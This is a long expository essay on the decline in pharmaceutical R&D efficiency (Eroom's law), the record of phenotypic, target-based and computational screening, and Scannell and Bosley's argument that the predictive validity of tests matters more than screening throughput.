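
Antibiotics are an extreme case because bacteria keep chemicals out so well. To see how target-based discovery performed across medicine, researchers have tallied the origins of first-in-class drugs, which act in a way no earlier approved drug did. The alternative is phenotypic discovery, in which researchers look for compounds that change a cell or animal in a desired way, whatever the target turns out to be.

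The two best-known counts of how first-in-class drugs were discovered seem to contradict each other. A count published in 2011 found 75 such drugs among the FDA's approvals from 1999 to 2008. Of the 50 that were small molecules, 28 came from phenotypic screening and only 17 from target-based work, although companies had concentrated on targets during that era. A 2014 count by three Novartis scientists extended the period to 2013 and traced 78 of 113 first-in-class drugs to target-based discovery.

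Much of the gap comes from biological drugs, mostly antibodies and other proteins. The 2011 count listed its 25 biological drugs separately, whereas the Novartis total of 78 includes 33. Counting all 25 as target-based would raise the earlier target-based total from 17 to 42, against an unchanged 28. That comparison is weak evidence about screening robots, however, because companies don't find antibodies by testing libraries of small molecules.

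Among small molecules alone, target-based drugs still outnumber the others in the Novartis count, by 45 to 33. The count's longer period matters because companies adopted the tools of target-based discovery around 1985, and the median target-based drug took 20 years from the first disclosure of its central idea to approval. Many drugs from the new approach therefore could not have been approved by 2008. All but four of the drugs that began without a target originated before 1985, so the 2011 count partly reflected how scientists worked before the change.

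The two groups also defined "phenotypic" differently. The Novartis scientists used "phenotypic screening" only for testing a large number of compounds without a target in mind, and found just eight drugs that qualified. The other 25 of their 33 started from a compound whose effects on the body pharmacologists already knew. The 2011 count used the term more broadly, and many of the drugs it classed as phenotypic did not come from a large screen of any kind, so it cannot show that phenotypic screens work better than target-based ones.

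Neither count shows how many projects of each type failed or how much they cost, so nobody can work out which approach gives more drugs for the money. The 2011 count includes 164 follower drugs, which work in the same way as an earlier drug. Of these, 83 came from target-based discovery and 30 from phenotypic assays. Once one drug has shown that acting on a target helps patients, a test against that target has much better predictive validity, and finding another compound that passes it is a sensible goal.

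Phenotypic screens can still find drugs that target-based screens cannot. The hepatitis C drug daclatasvir began as a hit in a screen on cells that carried the virus's replicating genetic material. It turned out to act on the viral protein NS5A. Chemists would have had little reason to choose NS5A as a target, because it is not an enzyme and so has no reaction for a conventional assay to measure.

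### Where drug candidates start now

In 2011 a group of screening specialists rejected as myths the charges that high-throughput screening had caused the industry's falling productivity and stifled creativity. They defended screening as one proven tool among several. The strongest evidence for their view is that the HIV drug maraviroc, the diabetes drug sitagliptin and eltrombopag, which raises platelet counts, all began as hits in large screens. So did the cancer drug sorafenib, which combinatorial chemists later claimed as their own. These medicines show that screening can supply a starting point that nobody would have designed, but not that it helped the industry find more medicines per dollar. The Novartis scientists, who thought target-based discovery successful, wrote in 2014 that screening and the other innovations of the previous 25 years had only recently begun to have a major effect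 on approvals.

More recent data cover 156 drug candidates described in the *Journal of Medicinal Chemistry* between 2018 and 2021. Many started from known molecules, such as the body's own signalling chemicals or compounds from a competitor's patent, and many others came from large screens. According to Atomwise, a company that develops software to replace physical screens, these two sources supplied more than 90% of the candidates, and screening by computer supplied about 1%. Cambridge MedChem Consulting notes that phenotypic screens were rare. These figures probably understate the long-run contribution of screening, because a competitor's patented compound may itself have begun as a screening hit.

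A screening hit also only partly determines the drug candidate developed from it. In the same sample, the average candidate weighed 85 daltons more than its original hit, and more than half of the candidates looked very different from their hits. Most of that change came from the slow, iterative work that follows a screen.

Early computational screening had a poor record. One chemist counted more than 700 computational screens against a single protein of the Covid virus, then tested predicted compounds in the laboratory and found them barely active.

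Atomwise published a much larger trial in 2024, covering 318 targets. Its neural network, AtomNet, uses three-dimensional structures to estimate how likely a molecule is to bind a protein. For 22 of the company's own targets, AtomNet scored a make-on-demand catalogue of 16 billion molecules. Software grouped the best-scoring molecules into families and picked the top one from each, without chemists selecting any by hand. The company then bought and tested an average of 440 compounds per target. At least one compound passed a dose-response test in 20 of the 22 projects, and on average 6.7% of the compounds tested passed. Reported hit rates for physical screens are typically between 0.001% and 0.15%.

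For the other 296 targets, academic laboratories tested about 85 compounds each and found at least one active compound for 215 of them, or 73%. Atomwise compares this with a success rate of about 50% for physical screens. For 70% of these targets, the training data included no active compound for the protein or a close relative, but the network did nearly as well on them as on the rest. Older methods usually needed many known examples.

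The comparison with physical screening is less decisive than it looks, partly because nobody ran a physical screen on the same targets alongside the software. The 73% figure is also based on tests at a single concentration. Laboratories followed up 49 of the projects and confirmed a hit in 84% of them. If those 49 were typical, about 61% of the academic targets would have a confirmed hit. The hits were also fairly weak, with a median effective concentration of about 15 micromolar, so chemists would usually have to improve them several hundredfold to make a drug.

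Even with those reservations, testing a few hundred well-chosen compounds did the job that companies had built robots to do by testing a million. Testing fewer compounds reduces the work of screening, which already took only days or weeks once the assay was ready.

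## The fall in new drugs per dollar of research

Screening was one of many steps in drug research that became cheaper. DNA sequencing, X-ray crystallography and computational chemistry also improved, in some cases as fast as computer chips. Over the same decades, the drug industry produced fewer and fewer new medicines per dollar of research. Jack Scannell, then an analyst at the investment firm Sanford Bernstein, and three colleagues measured this decline in a 2012 paper, *Diagnosing the decline in pharmaceutical R&D efficiency*, and named it Eroom's law. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

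### Sixty years of halving

The number of new drugs approved by the FDA per billion dollars of research and development spending halved about every nine years from 1950 to 2010, a trend known as Eroom's law. A new drug here is a chemical or biological substance that the FDA had not approved before. Scannell and colleagues took the spending figures from a survey by the industry's American trade association and adjusted them for inflation, since US consumer prices rose about ninefold over the period. The survey omits spending by companies outside the association, but the drug count includes their products, so the measure somewhat overstates the number of new drugs per dollar.

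The 2012 paper puts the total fall at about 80-fold over sixty years, which means halving every nine and a half years. Halving every nine years would give a fall of about 100-fold, so the two figures agree within rounding. Scannell later wrote of a fall of roughly a hundredfold. At either rate, the research cost of a new drug rose about 8% a year faster than inflation. According to *Future prospects for human genetics and genomics in drug discovery*, a billion dollars of research yielded about ten new drugs in the 1970s and less than one by 2000.

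New drugs per dollar of research fell almost entirely because spending rose. The FDA approved roughly 20 to 30 new drugs a year until around 2010. By 2010 the industry was spending something like 80 times as much as in 1950, after inflation, for about the same number of drugs a year.

Any explanation has to account for both the size of the decline and its steadiness. The rate of decline was similar from decade to decade, so a single event such as a new law or a wave of mergers can't fully explain it. Several moderate causes could, because their effects multiply. Four independent causes that each tripled the cost of a new drug would together raise it 81-fold.

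### Four proposed causes

Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes of the decline, one of which they called the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle if every new song had to be better than the Beatles, all the Beatles' records were free, and listeners never tired of them. New drugs face similar competition from older ones. When a drug's patent expires, its price often eventually falls to about a tenth of its old level, and the drug works as well as before. Generic drugs, the off-patent versions, rose from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90% in recent years.

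The stock of old drugs only grows, so this cause would produce a gradual decline, which matches the data. The effect could also be large, because the number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the difference it has to detect. If the comparison group already takes a good drug, and the new one adds only half the benefit it would over a placebo, the trial needs four times as many patients.

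The Beatles problem applies to some diseases more than others. Chemists discovered nearly all of today's antibiotics before 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s, and cheap generics have since discouraged research in both areas. Alzheimer's disease, by contrast, has no generic cure, yet most attempts to treat it have failed. Scannell argues that the success of old drugs pushes research money towards such diseases, where it produces fewer new drugs.

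The second cause is the "cautious regulator". After the thalidomide scandal, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, the Kefauver-Harris Amendment of 1962 required companies to prove to the FDA that their drugs worked. Later scandals led to further requirements, which regulators seldom removed. If this contributed to the decline, the decline should have happened in steps, and the record contains some. The yearly number of new drugs dropped sharply after 1962. In the 1990s the decline paused while the FDA cleared a backlog of applications and quickly approved the first effective HIV drugs.

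Regulation explains the later decades less well. Narayan, Irvin and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, describe a gradual loosening that began in the 1980s. They cite a finding that the share of approvals supported by two pivotal trials, the main tests of whether a drug works, fell from 81% in the mid-1990s to 53% by 2015–2017. Research costs per drug kept rising for most of that time. Fewer trials can still cost more if each one is larger or more complicated, so this evidence doesn't rule regulation out. Scannell would now rename the cause, because he thinks regulators reflect what society expects of them. He adds that few people would want to return to how doctors experimented on patients in 1950.

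The third cause, "throw money at it", is the habit of answering problems with more staff and bigger budgets. Such a habit would produce the observed pattern of rising spending and level approvals. It would also make spending follow profits. Research earned unusually high returns from at least the 1960s until about 2000, so companies had both the money and a reason to spend it. In the early 1960s the industry's net income was about twice its research budget, but by the early 2020s the research budget was larger. This cause explains where the extra money came from, but explaining why it bought so little also requires the other three.

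Scannell and colleagues called the fourth cause the "basic research–brute force" bias, a tendency to overestimate how much molecular biology and large-scale screening improve the chances that a compound will be safe and effective in people. The bias does most harm if it leads companies to abandon better methods.

In Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* (2026), Scannell gives the example of his co-author Brian Warrington, who worked with the pharmacologist James Black in the early 1970s on drugs that reduce stomach acid. As Scannell recalls, they optimised compounds partly in live animals, where one experiment could show how well a compound reduced acid, how the body handled it and what side effects it had. Each round was slow and covered very few compounds, but the chemists learned a great deal. In the early days of target-based discovery, by contrast, chemists optimised first for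 potency against a single protein and often ended up with compounds that were poor in every other respect and could not be fixed.

If this cause is real, the early steps should get cheaper while the success rate in trials does not improve. It can't explain much of the decline before the 1980s, because companies then had neither screening robots nor long lists of genes to work from.

### Have chemists already found the easy drugs?

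A common explanation for the decline is that chemists found the easiest drugs first, so new ones are harder to find. Scannell and colleagues considered this "low-hanging fruit" explanation less important than the Beatles problem, in which the old drugs make a new one less valuable even if it is just as easy to find.

They doubted that explanation because companies were producing drugs against only four or five new targets a year, and by most estimates the untouched targets would last for decades at that rate. The explanation is also hard to test, because drugs tend to seem easy to find in hindsight.

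Scannell still thinks that targets and possible compounds are plentiful, but he argues that diseases with good laboratory models have run short. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure identified drugs that worked in people. Once those drugs became generics, research on the same diseases was no longer profitable, so the models lost their commercial use. Companies were left with diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancers, for which models are poor at predicting whether a drug will work in people. His argument is close to the low-hanging-fruit explanation, except that the industry has used up the easy diseases instead of the easy targets.

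### Success in trials

Combinatorial chemistry and high-throughput screening should have given companies better candidates, and a larger share of those candidates should then have survived human trials. Scannell and colleagues found that the share had stayed about the same for 50 years. The averages that Filipova and colleagues collected allow a check by decade:

| Decade | Share of candidates approved | Candidates tested in people per approval |
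|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 10.3% | 9.7 |
| 1970s | 19.2% | 5.2 |
| 1980s | 20.5% | 4.9 |
| 1990s | 11.9% | 8.4 |
| 2000s | 9.3% | 10.8 |
| 2010s | 9.2% | 10.9 |

The success rate roughly doubled and then halved, so the first and last rows are nearly the same. The fall looks like evidence against screening, because it came just as companies adopted the new machines.

The early data are too limited to support that reading. Studies of the 1960s to 1980s relied mostly on company surveys and seldom covered more than 300 candidates, while later ones used databases with over 1,000. One study of 1983–1986 found a success rate of 20% for American firms and 31% for a small group of foreign ones. For the 1990s, two studies with overlapping periods but different data found rates of 11% and 19%. Smietana, Siatkowski and Møller's *Trends in clinical success rates* (2016) reports a fall from 16.4% in 1996–1999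 to 7.5% in 2008–2011, followed by a recovery to 11.6% in 2012–2014. pharmaphorum's *Clinical development rates are falling* uses figures from the data company Citeline and reports another drop, from 10.4% in 2014 to 6.7%.

The choice of diseases also affects the average success rate. Norstella gives a rate of 4.7% for cancer drugs and 19.1% for blood disorder drugs, and cancer makes up a growing share of the industry's projects. The shift toward cancer probably explains only part of the recent drop. If cancer drugs went from 20% to 40% of all candidates, and the rest succeeded 10% of the time, the overall rate would fall by about one percentage point.

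None of these series shows the lasting improvement that better early research should have produced. The drug record's clearest evidence about parallel experiments is that companies multiplied the number of compounds they could make and test, but the candidates they chose were no more likely to become medicines. According to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma R&D pipeline shrinks for 1st time in 30 years* (2026), the number of drugs in development rose from 5,995 in 2001 to 23,875 in 2025. Yearly approvals only about doubled over roughly the same period.

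Screening did not necessarily cause the decline. At one halving every nine years, the number of drugs per dollar had already fallen about 22-fold by 1990, before most companies had screening robots, and it fell less than fivefold over the next 20 years.

Failure in trials also explains too little of the rise in cost. The cost of an approved drug is the average spending per candidate multiplied by the number of candidates per approval. From the 1960s to the 2010s, the number of candidates per approval rose only from about ten to about eleven, so nearly all of the increase came from higher spending per candidate. Even measured from the 1980s, when fewer candidates failed, the number per approval rose only 2.2-fold, while the cost per drug rose about sevenfold between 1985 and 2010.

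Most of that money is spent on testing in people. The Century of Biology's *AI Versus Eroom's Law* (2026), an essay by a biotech investor, cites a report for the US health department that attributes 7% of out-of-pocket development costs to non-clinical research and about 68% to clinical trials. Free laboratory work would therefore save a company 7%, unless the work also produced better candidates. The essay also quotes George Yancopoulos, co-founder of the drug company Regeneron, who said that a trial cost $10,000 per patient when the firm began in 1988 and can now cost as much as $500,000. Laboratory research is a larger share of costs, about 30%, for a small company that sells its drug after Phase II.

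Nobody knows what the success rate would have been without the new tools. Companies were moving into harder diseases, and better chemistry may have prevented a worse decline. Screening could also have done harm by displacing methods like Black's, as Scannell suspects, but a flat success rate is consistent with either effect. The flat rate does rule out the large net gain that buyers of the machines expected.

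### The break around 2010

The 2012 paper's data ended in 2010, about when the trend changed. In *Breaking Eroom's Law* (2020), Michael Ringel, Scannell and two colleagues found that drugs per dollar had stopped falling and had risen modestly. In the investment firm a16z's *Journal Club* (2020), Pande, Richardson and Conde called the change "critical and exciting" and asked whether the law was broken for good.

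Much of the improvement came from genetics and rare diseases. The easiest case is a disease in which one broken gene leaves the body without a protein that a drug can replace. *ENPP1 in Blood and Bone*, a review of one such disorder, cites an 88% chance of approval for protein replacement therapies that enter Phase I, compared with 15% for all other drugs. Researchers know what causes these diseases before they begin, so they need to search far less.

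By 2026 Scannell thought that the number of new drugs per dollar had "bumped around flat" since 2010. He told Lubroth that it had stopped getting worse but had not started to climb. The Century of Biology still describes the decline as having steadily continued. Trial costs have risen steadily, but Scannell does not think drugs per dollar have kept falling. Since yearly approvals have roughly doubled, a flat ratio means real spending has roughly doubled too.

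Annual approvals have levelled off at their new height. BioCentury's *FDA approves seven NMEs in December* (2026) gives totals of 55 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025. The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* (2026) lists 46 approvals by 9 October, so the 2026 total will probably exceed 2025's.

Costs and returns look worse. The consultancy Deloitte tracks a group of the largest drug companies, currently 20. Its report *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move* puts the average cost of bringing a drug from discovery to launch, including failures, at $1.19 billion in 2010 and $2.67 billion in 2025. Consumer prices rose by nearly half in that time, so the real increase is about 50%. At that rate, real costs would double in about 26 years, compared with nine under Eroom's law. Part of the increase may reflect the price of buying drugs from smaller firms, which supply most of these companies'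 late-stage projects.

The expected return on those projects fell from 10.1% a year in 2010 to 1.2% in 2022, then recovered to 7.0% in 2025. According to Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom*, the 2025 figure is 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs, the new treatments for obesity and diabetes. The median company's return barely rose, from 3.8% in 2024 to 4.0% in 2025. Scannell thinks returns across the industry have probably been below the cost of capital in recent years, meaning that investors could have expected more from other investments with similar risk.

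### Disputes over the measure

Eroom's law gives every approval the same weight. A drug that the FDA approved in September 2026 for a disease affecting about one person in a million counts as much as orforglipron, an obesity pill that the agency approved that April. The count also leaves out later discoveries about a drug. Adalimumab (Humira) was counted once, as a treatment for rheumatoid arthritis, but doctors now use it for several other diseases.

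Many approved drugs are not widely used. *New drugs and their performance 10 years after approval* followed 190 drugs approved from 2004 to 2011 and found that only 49% reached the top 3,000 products within ten years. Sales are a poor measure of the value of a drug for a rare disease, but the result suggests that doubling the number of approvals could bring much less than twice the benefit.

The evidence behind each approval has changed too. Narayan and colleagues found that the average number of trials per approval fell from 3.41 in 2016 to 1.39 in 2024, when 69% of new drugs relied on a single trial. If companies now need less proof, that may explain some of the improvement since 2010. Companies also needed less proof in the early decades of Scannell and colleagues' series, because before 1962 they didn't have to prove that a drug worked. Some of the cheap drugs of the 1950s would not have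 passed a modern trial, which makes the long decline look steeper than it was.

The measure also has a timing problem. It divides this year's approvals by this year's spending, but the approved drugs come from research that began a decade or more earlier. This lag hardly affects the trend if spending grows at a steady rate. With growth of 8% a year, using the spending of ten years earlier would roughly double the number of drugs per dollar in every year, and the number would still halve every nine years. Scannell and colleagues tried a five-year lag and found the same pattern. A turning point in the trend is harder to interpret, because if companies slow the growth of their budgets, the ratio improves for about a decade while drugs from earlier research keep arriving, even if research is no more productive.

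Estimates of the cost of a single drug are less certain still. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares two well-known estimates. The lower is a median of $985 million, based on public accounts for 63 drugs, mostly from small and mid-sized firms. The higher is an average of about $2.8 billion, based on confidential data on 106 products from ten large companies. Eroom's law uses industry-wide totals for new drugs and research spending, so it doesn't require deciding which failures to count in the cost of each successful drug.

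The hardest objection to settle is that the mix of diseases has changed. Half of the 46 drugs in *Advancing Health Through Innovation*, the FDA's report on 2025, had orphan status, which the agency gives to treatments for rare diseases. These drugs can be a great advance for people who had no treatment before, but each reaches few people, and Scannell notes that the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen since 2010. The number of new drugs per dollar may therefore have stopped falling while the number of patients helped per dollar continued to fall.

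## Why a slightly worse test can cancel a hundredfold rise in throughput

Drug companies tested far more compounds from the 1990s onwards, but the ones they took into human trials failed about as often as before. Their tests may have been poor guides to what helps patients. Scannell and Bosley (2016) calculated in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that a change of 0.1 in the correlation between test results and results in patients can outweigh a tenfold, and sometimes a hundredfold, change in the number of candidates tested.

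### Scores and true values

In Scannell and Bosley's model, each candidate has a test score, such as how tightly it binds a protein, and a true value, which is how well it would do on the outcome that matters. They usually take that outcome to be regulatory approval. Across the pool of candidates, score and true value follow a bivariate normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. Scannell and Bosley measure a test's predictive validity as the correlation between the two, written ρ (rho). The test ranks candidates perfectly at ρ = 1 and no better than chance at ρ = 0.

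Reliability is how consistent a test's results are when someone repeats it. A laboratory can improve reliability by running the test more often and averaging the results, which reduces random error. Averaging does not improve validity, because it does not change the ways in which a mouse differs from a patient.

A company advances the candidates that score above some threshold. The height of the threshold depends on throughput, because a company that wants one candidate from the top thousandth should expect to test a thousand. A candidate counts as good if its true value is above a second threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of good candidates that pass the test, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of bad ones that pass. If the pool starts with *A* good candidates and *U* bad ones, the ratio of good to bad after one stage is

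Q₁ = (A/U) × (TPR₁/FPR₁)

and after three stages, such as discovery, animal tests and clinical trials, it is

Q₃ = (A/U) × (TPR₁/FPR₁) × (TPR₂/FPR₂) × (TPR₃/FPR₃)

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is good, and each stage of testing passes half of the good candidates that reach it and 5% of the bad ones. Each stage then multiplies the ratio of good to bad candidates by ten, so after three stages there is about one good candidate for every bad one. If each stage passes 10% of the bad candidates instead, the three stages multiply the ratio by only 125, which leaves about eight bad candidates for every good one.

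A company can lower the false-positive rate by raising the threshold, but it then rejects more good candidates too. With a poor test, the true-positive rate falls almost as fast as the false-positive rate, so testing more candidates and choosing more strictly achieves little.

### Ten thousand candidates or a million

The following calculation is an illustration that uses Scannell and Bosley's assumptions. Measure scores and true values in standard deviations from the average. A candidate's true value *R* is then

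R = ρY + √(1 − ρ²) × E

where *Y* is its score and *E* stands for everything the test misses. *E* averages zero whatever the score. If a laboratory tests *n* candidates and picks the top scorer, the expected true value of its choice is therefore ρ times the expected highest score among *n* candidates.

| Candidates tested | Expected top score | Expected true value of top scorer, ρ = 0.4 | Expected true value of top scorer, ρ = 0.5 |
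|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.54 | 1.93 |
| 1 million | 4.86 | 1.94 | 2.43 |
| 100 million | 5.71 | 2.28 | 2.85 |

A laboratory that tests 10,000 candidates at ρ = 0.5 does about as well as one that tests a million at ρ = 0.4 (1.93 against 1.94), so the drop of 0.1 in ρ cancels a hundredfold rise in throughput. At higher throughput, the same drop cancels an even larger rise. A laboratory testing at ρ = 0.4 would have to cover about a billion candidates to match one that tests a million at ρ = 0.5.

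This happens because the top score rises very slowly as the pool grows. Going from 10,000 candidates to a million raises it by only one standard deviation, and only the fraction ρ of that is a real improvement. Extra throughput therefore helps most in a laboratory that already has a good test. The hundredfold increase adds 0.9 standard deviations of true value at ρ = 0.9, but only 0.1 at ρ = 0.1.

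Scannell and Bosley use a different measure, the share of selected candidates that are good. Over much of the range they examined, a change of 0.1 in ρ affected this share more than a tenfold change in throughput. *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, a 2022 paper by Scannell, Bosley and colleagues, assumes that one candidate in 1,000 is good and that a company selects only from the top ten-thousandth. Raising ρ from 0.4 to 0.5 then doubles the share from 5% to 10%. Without a better test, the company would need about 40 times the throughput to get the same improvement. The hundredfold figure is therefore towards the upper end, but even fortyfold is large for a difference in ρ that Scannell and Bosley think most drug researchers would dismiss as experimental noise.

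In a simulation by Scannell and Bosley, one good test worked better than several mediocre ones used in a row. One candidate in ten was good, and the threshold for each test was the score of the top tenth. One test with a validity of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for each good one it found, while two tests at 0.7 needed 33 and three at 0.6 needed 70. The single test also let through a smaller proportion of bad candidates.

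How much a second test adds depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the first. If its results correlate strongly with the first test's but only weakly with outcomes in patients, using it can make the selection worse. Scannell described to Lubroth an example of what he jokingly calls "uncorrelated wrongness". He co-founded a company around compounds that had protected nerve cells against very different kinds of damage in macaques, rats, mice and pigs. Each of those models is probably a poor guide to people, but for different reasons, so success in all of them is more convincing than repeated success in one.

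### How good disease models retire themselves

If small differences in validity matter this much, a gradual fall in the validity of the tests in use could have cancelled most of the benefit of the new machines. Scannell and Bosley suggest how validity could fall even if no single test got worse. Researchers stop using a good disease model once the drugs it led to have become cheap generics. A poor model leads to few good drugs, so the disease remains untreated and researchers keep using the model because they have nothing better.

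Laboratory models of stomach acid secretion, an example of the first kind, led to two families of drugs that worked so well that there was little reason to look for more. Cancer models are an example of the second. The US National Cancer Institute routinely screened compounds on two lines of mouse leukaemia cells from 1955, and on 60 human cancer cell lines from 1985. Scannell and colleagues point out that such cells grow fast, as some blood cancers do, doubling every one to four days. Some colon cancers take ten weeks or more to double. The drugs that came out of these screens cured some rare, fast-growing cancers, such as childhood leukaemias, but did little for most patients with advanced disease. Fast-growing cell lines still remained a standard tool for decades.

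Stroke research shows how low validity can be even when scientists know what causes a disease. A 2007 review that Scannell and colleagues quote counted at least 883 drugs that had shown some benefit in animals with strokes. Researchers had tried 97 of them in people, and only aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug alteplase clearly worked. Part of the problem was timing, since in studies of one failed drug, tirilazad, the median delay between stroke and treatment was ten minutes in animals and five hours in people.

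The retirement of good models would help explain why success rates in trials ended up about where they started, since worse models would have offset the gains from better machines. But nobody has measured the average validity of the models in use at different dates, so the hypothesis rests on examples. Scannell and colleagues also cite an analysis of about 10,000 drugs, in which every attempt to treat duodenal ulcers with one class of acid blocker succeeded, and every attempt to treat strokes and related conditions by blocking a receptor called NMDA failed. This shows how much diseases differ, but not a decline over time. Also, once one drug in a class has succeeded, later ones are more likely to succeed.

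Scannell and Bosley go further and attribute much of the fall in new drugs per dollar to the loss of good models. This claim is harder to accept because most of the rise in cost per drug came from higher spending on each candidate. Their hypothesis better explains why the machines didn't improve a candidate's odds of success than why trials became so expensive.

They extend the same idea to academic research, where many published results have failed to replicate. In their simulation, models with high validity also tended to give repeatable results, because validity and repeatability both depend on a strong signal. If researchers answer their questions with the best models and then stop using them, the remaining models will be noisier on average.

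Companies may also have lowered validity themselves by choosing cheap, fast tests. Scannell and colleagues contrast the failed antibiotic screens of the 1990s with the work of Gerhard Domagk, who discovered the first sulfa drug in 1932 after testing probably no more than several hundred dyes. The drug protected infected mice but had no effect on bacteria in a dish, because it works only after the body converts it into its active form, so a screen on a purified bacterial protein would have missed it.

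Scannell and colleagues calculate that the best of 200 compounds on a test with a validity of 0.8 is more likely to work in people than the best of ten million on a test with a validity of 0.2. In the terms of the table above, the expected true values are about 2.2 and 1.1. However, both validities are assumed, and the libraries of the 1990s were badly suited to antibiotics. The later companies also wanted drugs that killed a wide range of bacteria, which are harder to find. Scannell and colleagues reply that Domagk had little chemistry to choose from either, and that tests like his went on to find many broad-spectrum antibiotics between the 1940s and the 1960s.

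Hepatitis C is an example of the reverse, where a better test led to new drugs. Scientists isolated the virus in 1989 but could barely grow it in cells, so they had no good way to test drugs against it. In 1999 a German group made replicons, shortened versions of the viral genome that copy themselves reliably inside cultured cells. A replicon lacks the genes for the virus's outer structure but keeps the copying machinery that drugs can attack. Companies used replicons to develop three classes of drug, which together made the chronic infection curable. They also ran high-throughput screens on cells containing replicons, combining automation with a good test.

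### A fixed library against repeated rounds

The 2012 paper that named Eroom's law makes a second argument against brute force. A library of a million compounds covers almost none of chemical space, the set of all molecules chemists could make. Older projects found major drugs by iterative search, after making fewer than 1,000 compounds.

Libraries have grown since then, but so has the number of available compounds. According to *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, suppliers now list close to 100 billion molecules for sale and could make more than 4 trillion on demand. A library of a million compounds would contain about one four-millionth of those 4 trillion.

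Extending the earlier illustration shows why so few compounds might be enough. Suppose a chemist tests ten compounds at ρ = 0.5 and picks the best, which has an expected true value of 0.77. The chemist then makes ten variants of it, whose true values centre on that of the parent and vary half as much as those in the original pool. Picking the best variant adds 0.38. After three rounds of variants, the chemist has made 40 compounds and reached an expected true value of about 1.92, which is what a brute-force search achieves with 10,000.

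In real projects, variants may run into a limit that no small change can overcome, and the test may rank close relatives less accurately than very different compounds. Iteration also magnifies a systematic fault in the test. If the test measures how tightly a compound binds but not whether it reaches the tissue, each round can take the chemist further from a usable drug. The pharmacologist James Black and his colleagues avoided some of this danger by testing compounds on living tissue. Scannell recalls that they used pieces of beating guinea pig heart to develop beta blockers, a class of heart drugs. Algorithms that choose experiments automate this kind of loop and depend on the quality of the test in the same way.

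### How far to trust the model

Companies almost never know a test's validity, the central quantity in the model. To measure it directly, a company would have to try a representative sample of drug candidates in people, including those that failed the test. In practice, only the candidates that pass reach human trials, so nobody learns how many good ones the test rejected.

The samples would also have to be very large, because telling a validity of 0.5 from one of 0.4 with the usual statistical confidence takes roughly 1,000 drugs for each test. Scannell and Bosley estimate that only about 1,000 drug molecules have been approved for all diseases combined. Any one disease therefore has too few drugs to detect a difference that can cancel a hundredfold rise in throughput.

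Scannell and colleagues think rough estimates would still be worth having. Where enough drugs have gone into human trials, a company can run a set of them through a new test and see whether it separates those that work from those that don't. Elsewhere, experts can score how closely a model resembles the human disease. One framework, which a co-author of the 2022 paper developed, compares animal models with patients on eight points, including genetics, symptoms and response to known drugs. Setting it up for Alzheimer's disease would take an expert several weeks, and scoring each rodent model would take another week or two. Scannell and colleagues propose checking such methods against past projects to see whether they would have picked the right models.

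The results also depend on assuming a normal distribution, under which the best score in a million is only about a quarter higher than the best in 10,000. Scannell and Bosley repeated their analysis with other distributions, with often similar but sometimes different results. If a pool contains a few candidates far better than the rest, and the test can identify them, a bigger search is worth more than the table indicates. It is worth less if the highest scores come mostly from errors, as they often do in screens with many sticky or fluorescent compounds.

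Computer screening provides evidence on both possibilities. Docking software fits a virtual model of each molecule into a protein's structure and scores the fit. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* compares searches of 2.6 billion and 7 million molecules against the same receptor. The larger search produced more potent compounds, and a higher proportion of its top-scoring molecules bound to the receptor. The comparison is weak, however, because the researchers tested only 34 molecules from the smaller search in the laboratory. *Recent Advances in Omics, Computational Models, and Advanced Screening Methods* notes that docking scores improve only logarithmically with library size, and that larger libraries contain more molecules that score well because of flaws in the software.

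These docking results agree with the model, because a larger search should help when the score carries real information about binding. But success here meant binding and activity in the laboratory, and a company can get much better at finding molecules that bind a protein without getting better at choosing proteins that matter in the disease. Scannell told Lubroth that the best combination is "quality plus quantity", and that feeding AI data from poor biological models only increases "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

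### Why companies underinvest in better tests

If validity matters so much, companies should be willing to pay a lot for it. Scannell and colleagues estimate that raising the combined validity of all the work before human trials by 0.1 could be worth tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars per candidate entering Phase I. They put the cost of delivering one such candidate at about $100 million, including failures. Several of them, including Scannell, work for or own shares in firms that sell research tools or advice, so they have an interest in a high estimate. The model implies that higher validity is worth more, but the dollar amounts depend on assumed costs and profits.

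*Tripartite models for estimating the value of drug candidates and decision tools* (Mellnik and Scannell, 2025) argues that the industry's standard valuation method, risk-adjusted net present value, can't detect this benefit. The method multiplies the expected reward from a drug by its chance of passing each stage and subtracts the expected costs. It uses a single probability for each stage, which doesn't distinguish between good and bad drugs that pass.

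Suppose 20% of the drugs entering a trial are good. A noisy trial passes 60% of the good drugs and 35% of the bad ones, so 40% of all the drugs pass, and 30% of those are good. A more accurate trial passes all the good drugs and 25% of the bad ones, so 40% still pass, but half of those are good. The standard method assigns both trials the same 40% pass rate, so it values them equally unless someone adjusts the later probabilities by guesswork.

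Mellnik and Scannell's alternative tracks a trial's observed result, the result it would have without random error, and the drug's real capacity to succeed. In their example with four stages of development, a candidate starts with about a 5% chance of earning a worthwhile return, and one that passes every stage has a 38% chance. When they set the validity of every test to zero, candidates pass each stage as often as before, but one that passes all four still has only a 5% chance.

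Their work also shows that improving a test helps less when the test is already fairly good and passes many candidates. In an example with a single trial that passes 39% of candidates, raising the validity from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the chance that a successful drug is worth having by 18% in relative terms. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases that chance by only 1.5%. Such a trial can raise the share of good candidates at most about 2.6-fold, and a fairly good one already comes close to that limit. An early screen that picks one compound in 10,000 has far more room to improve.

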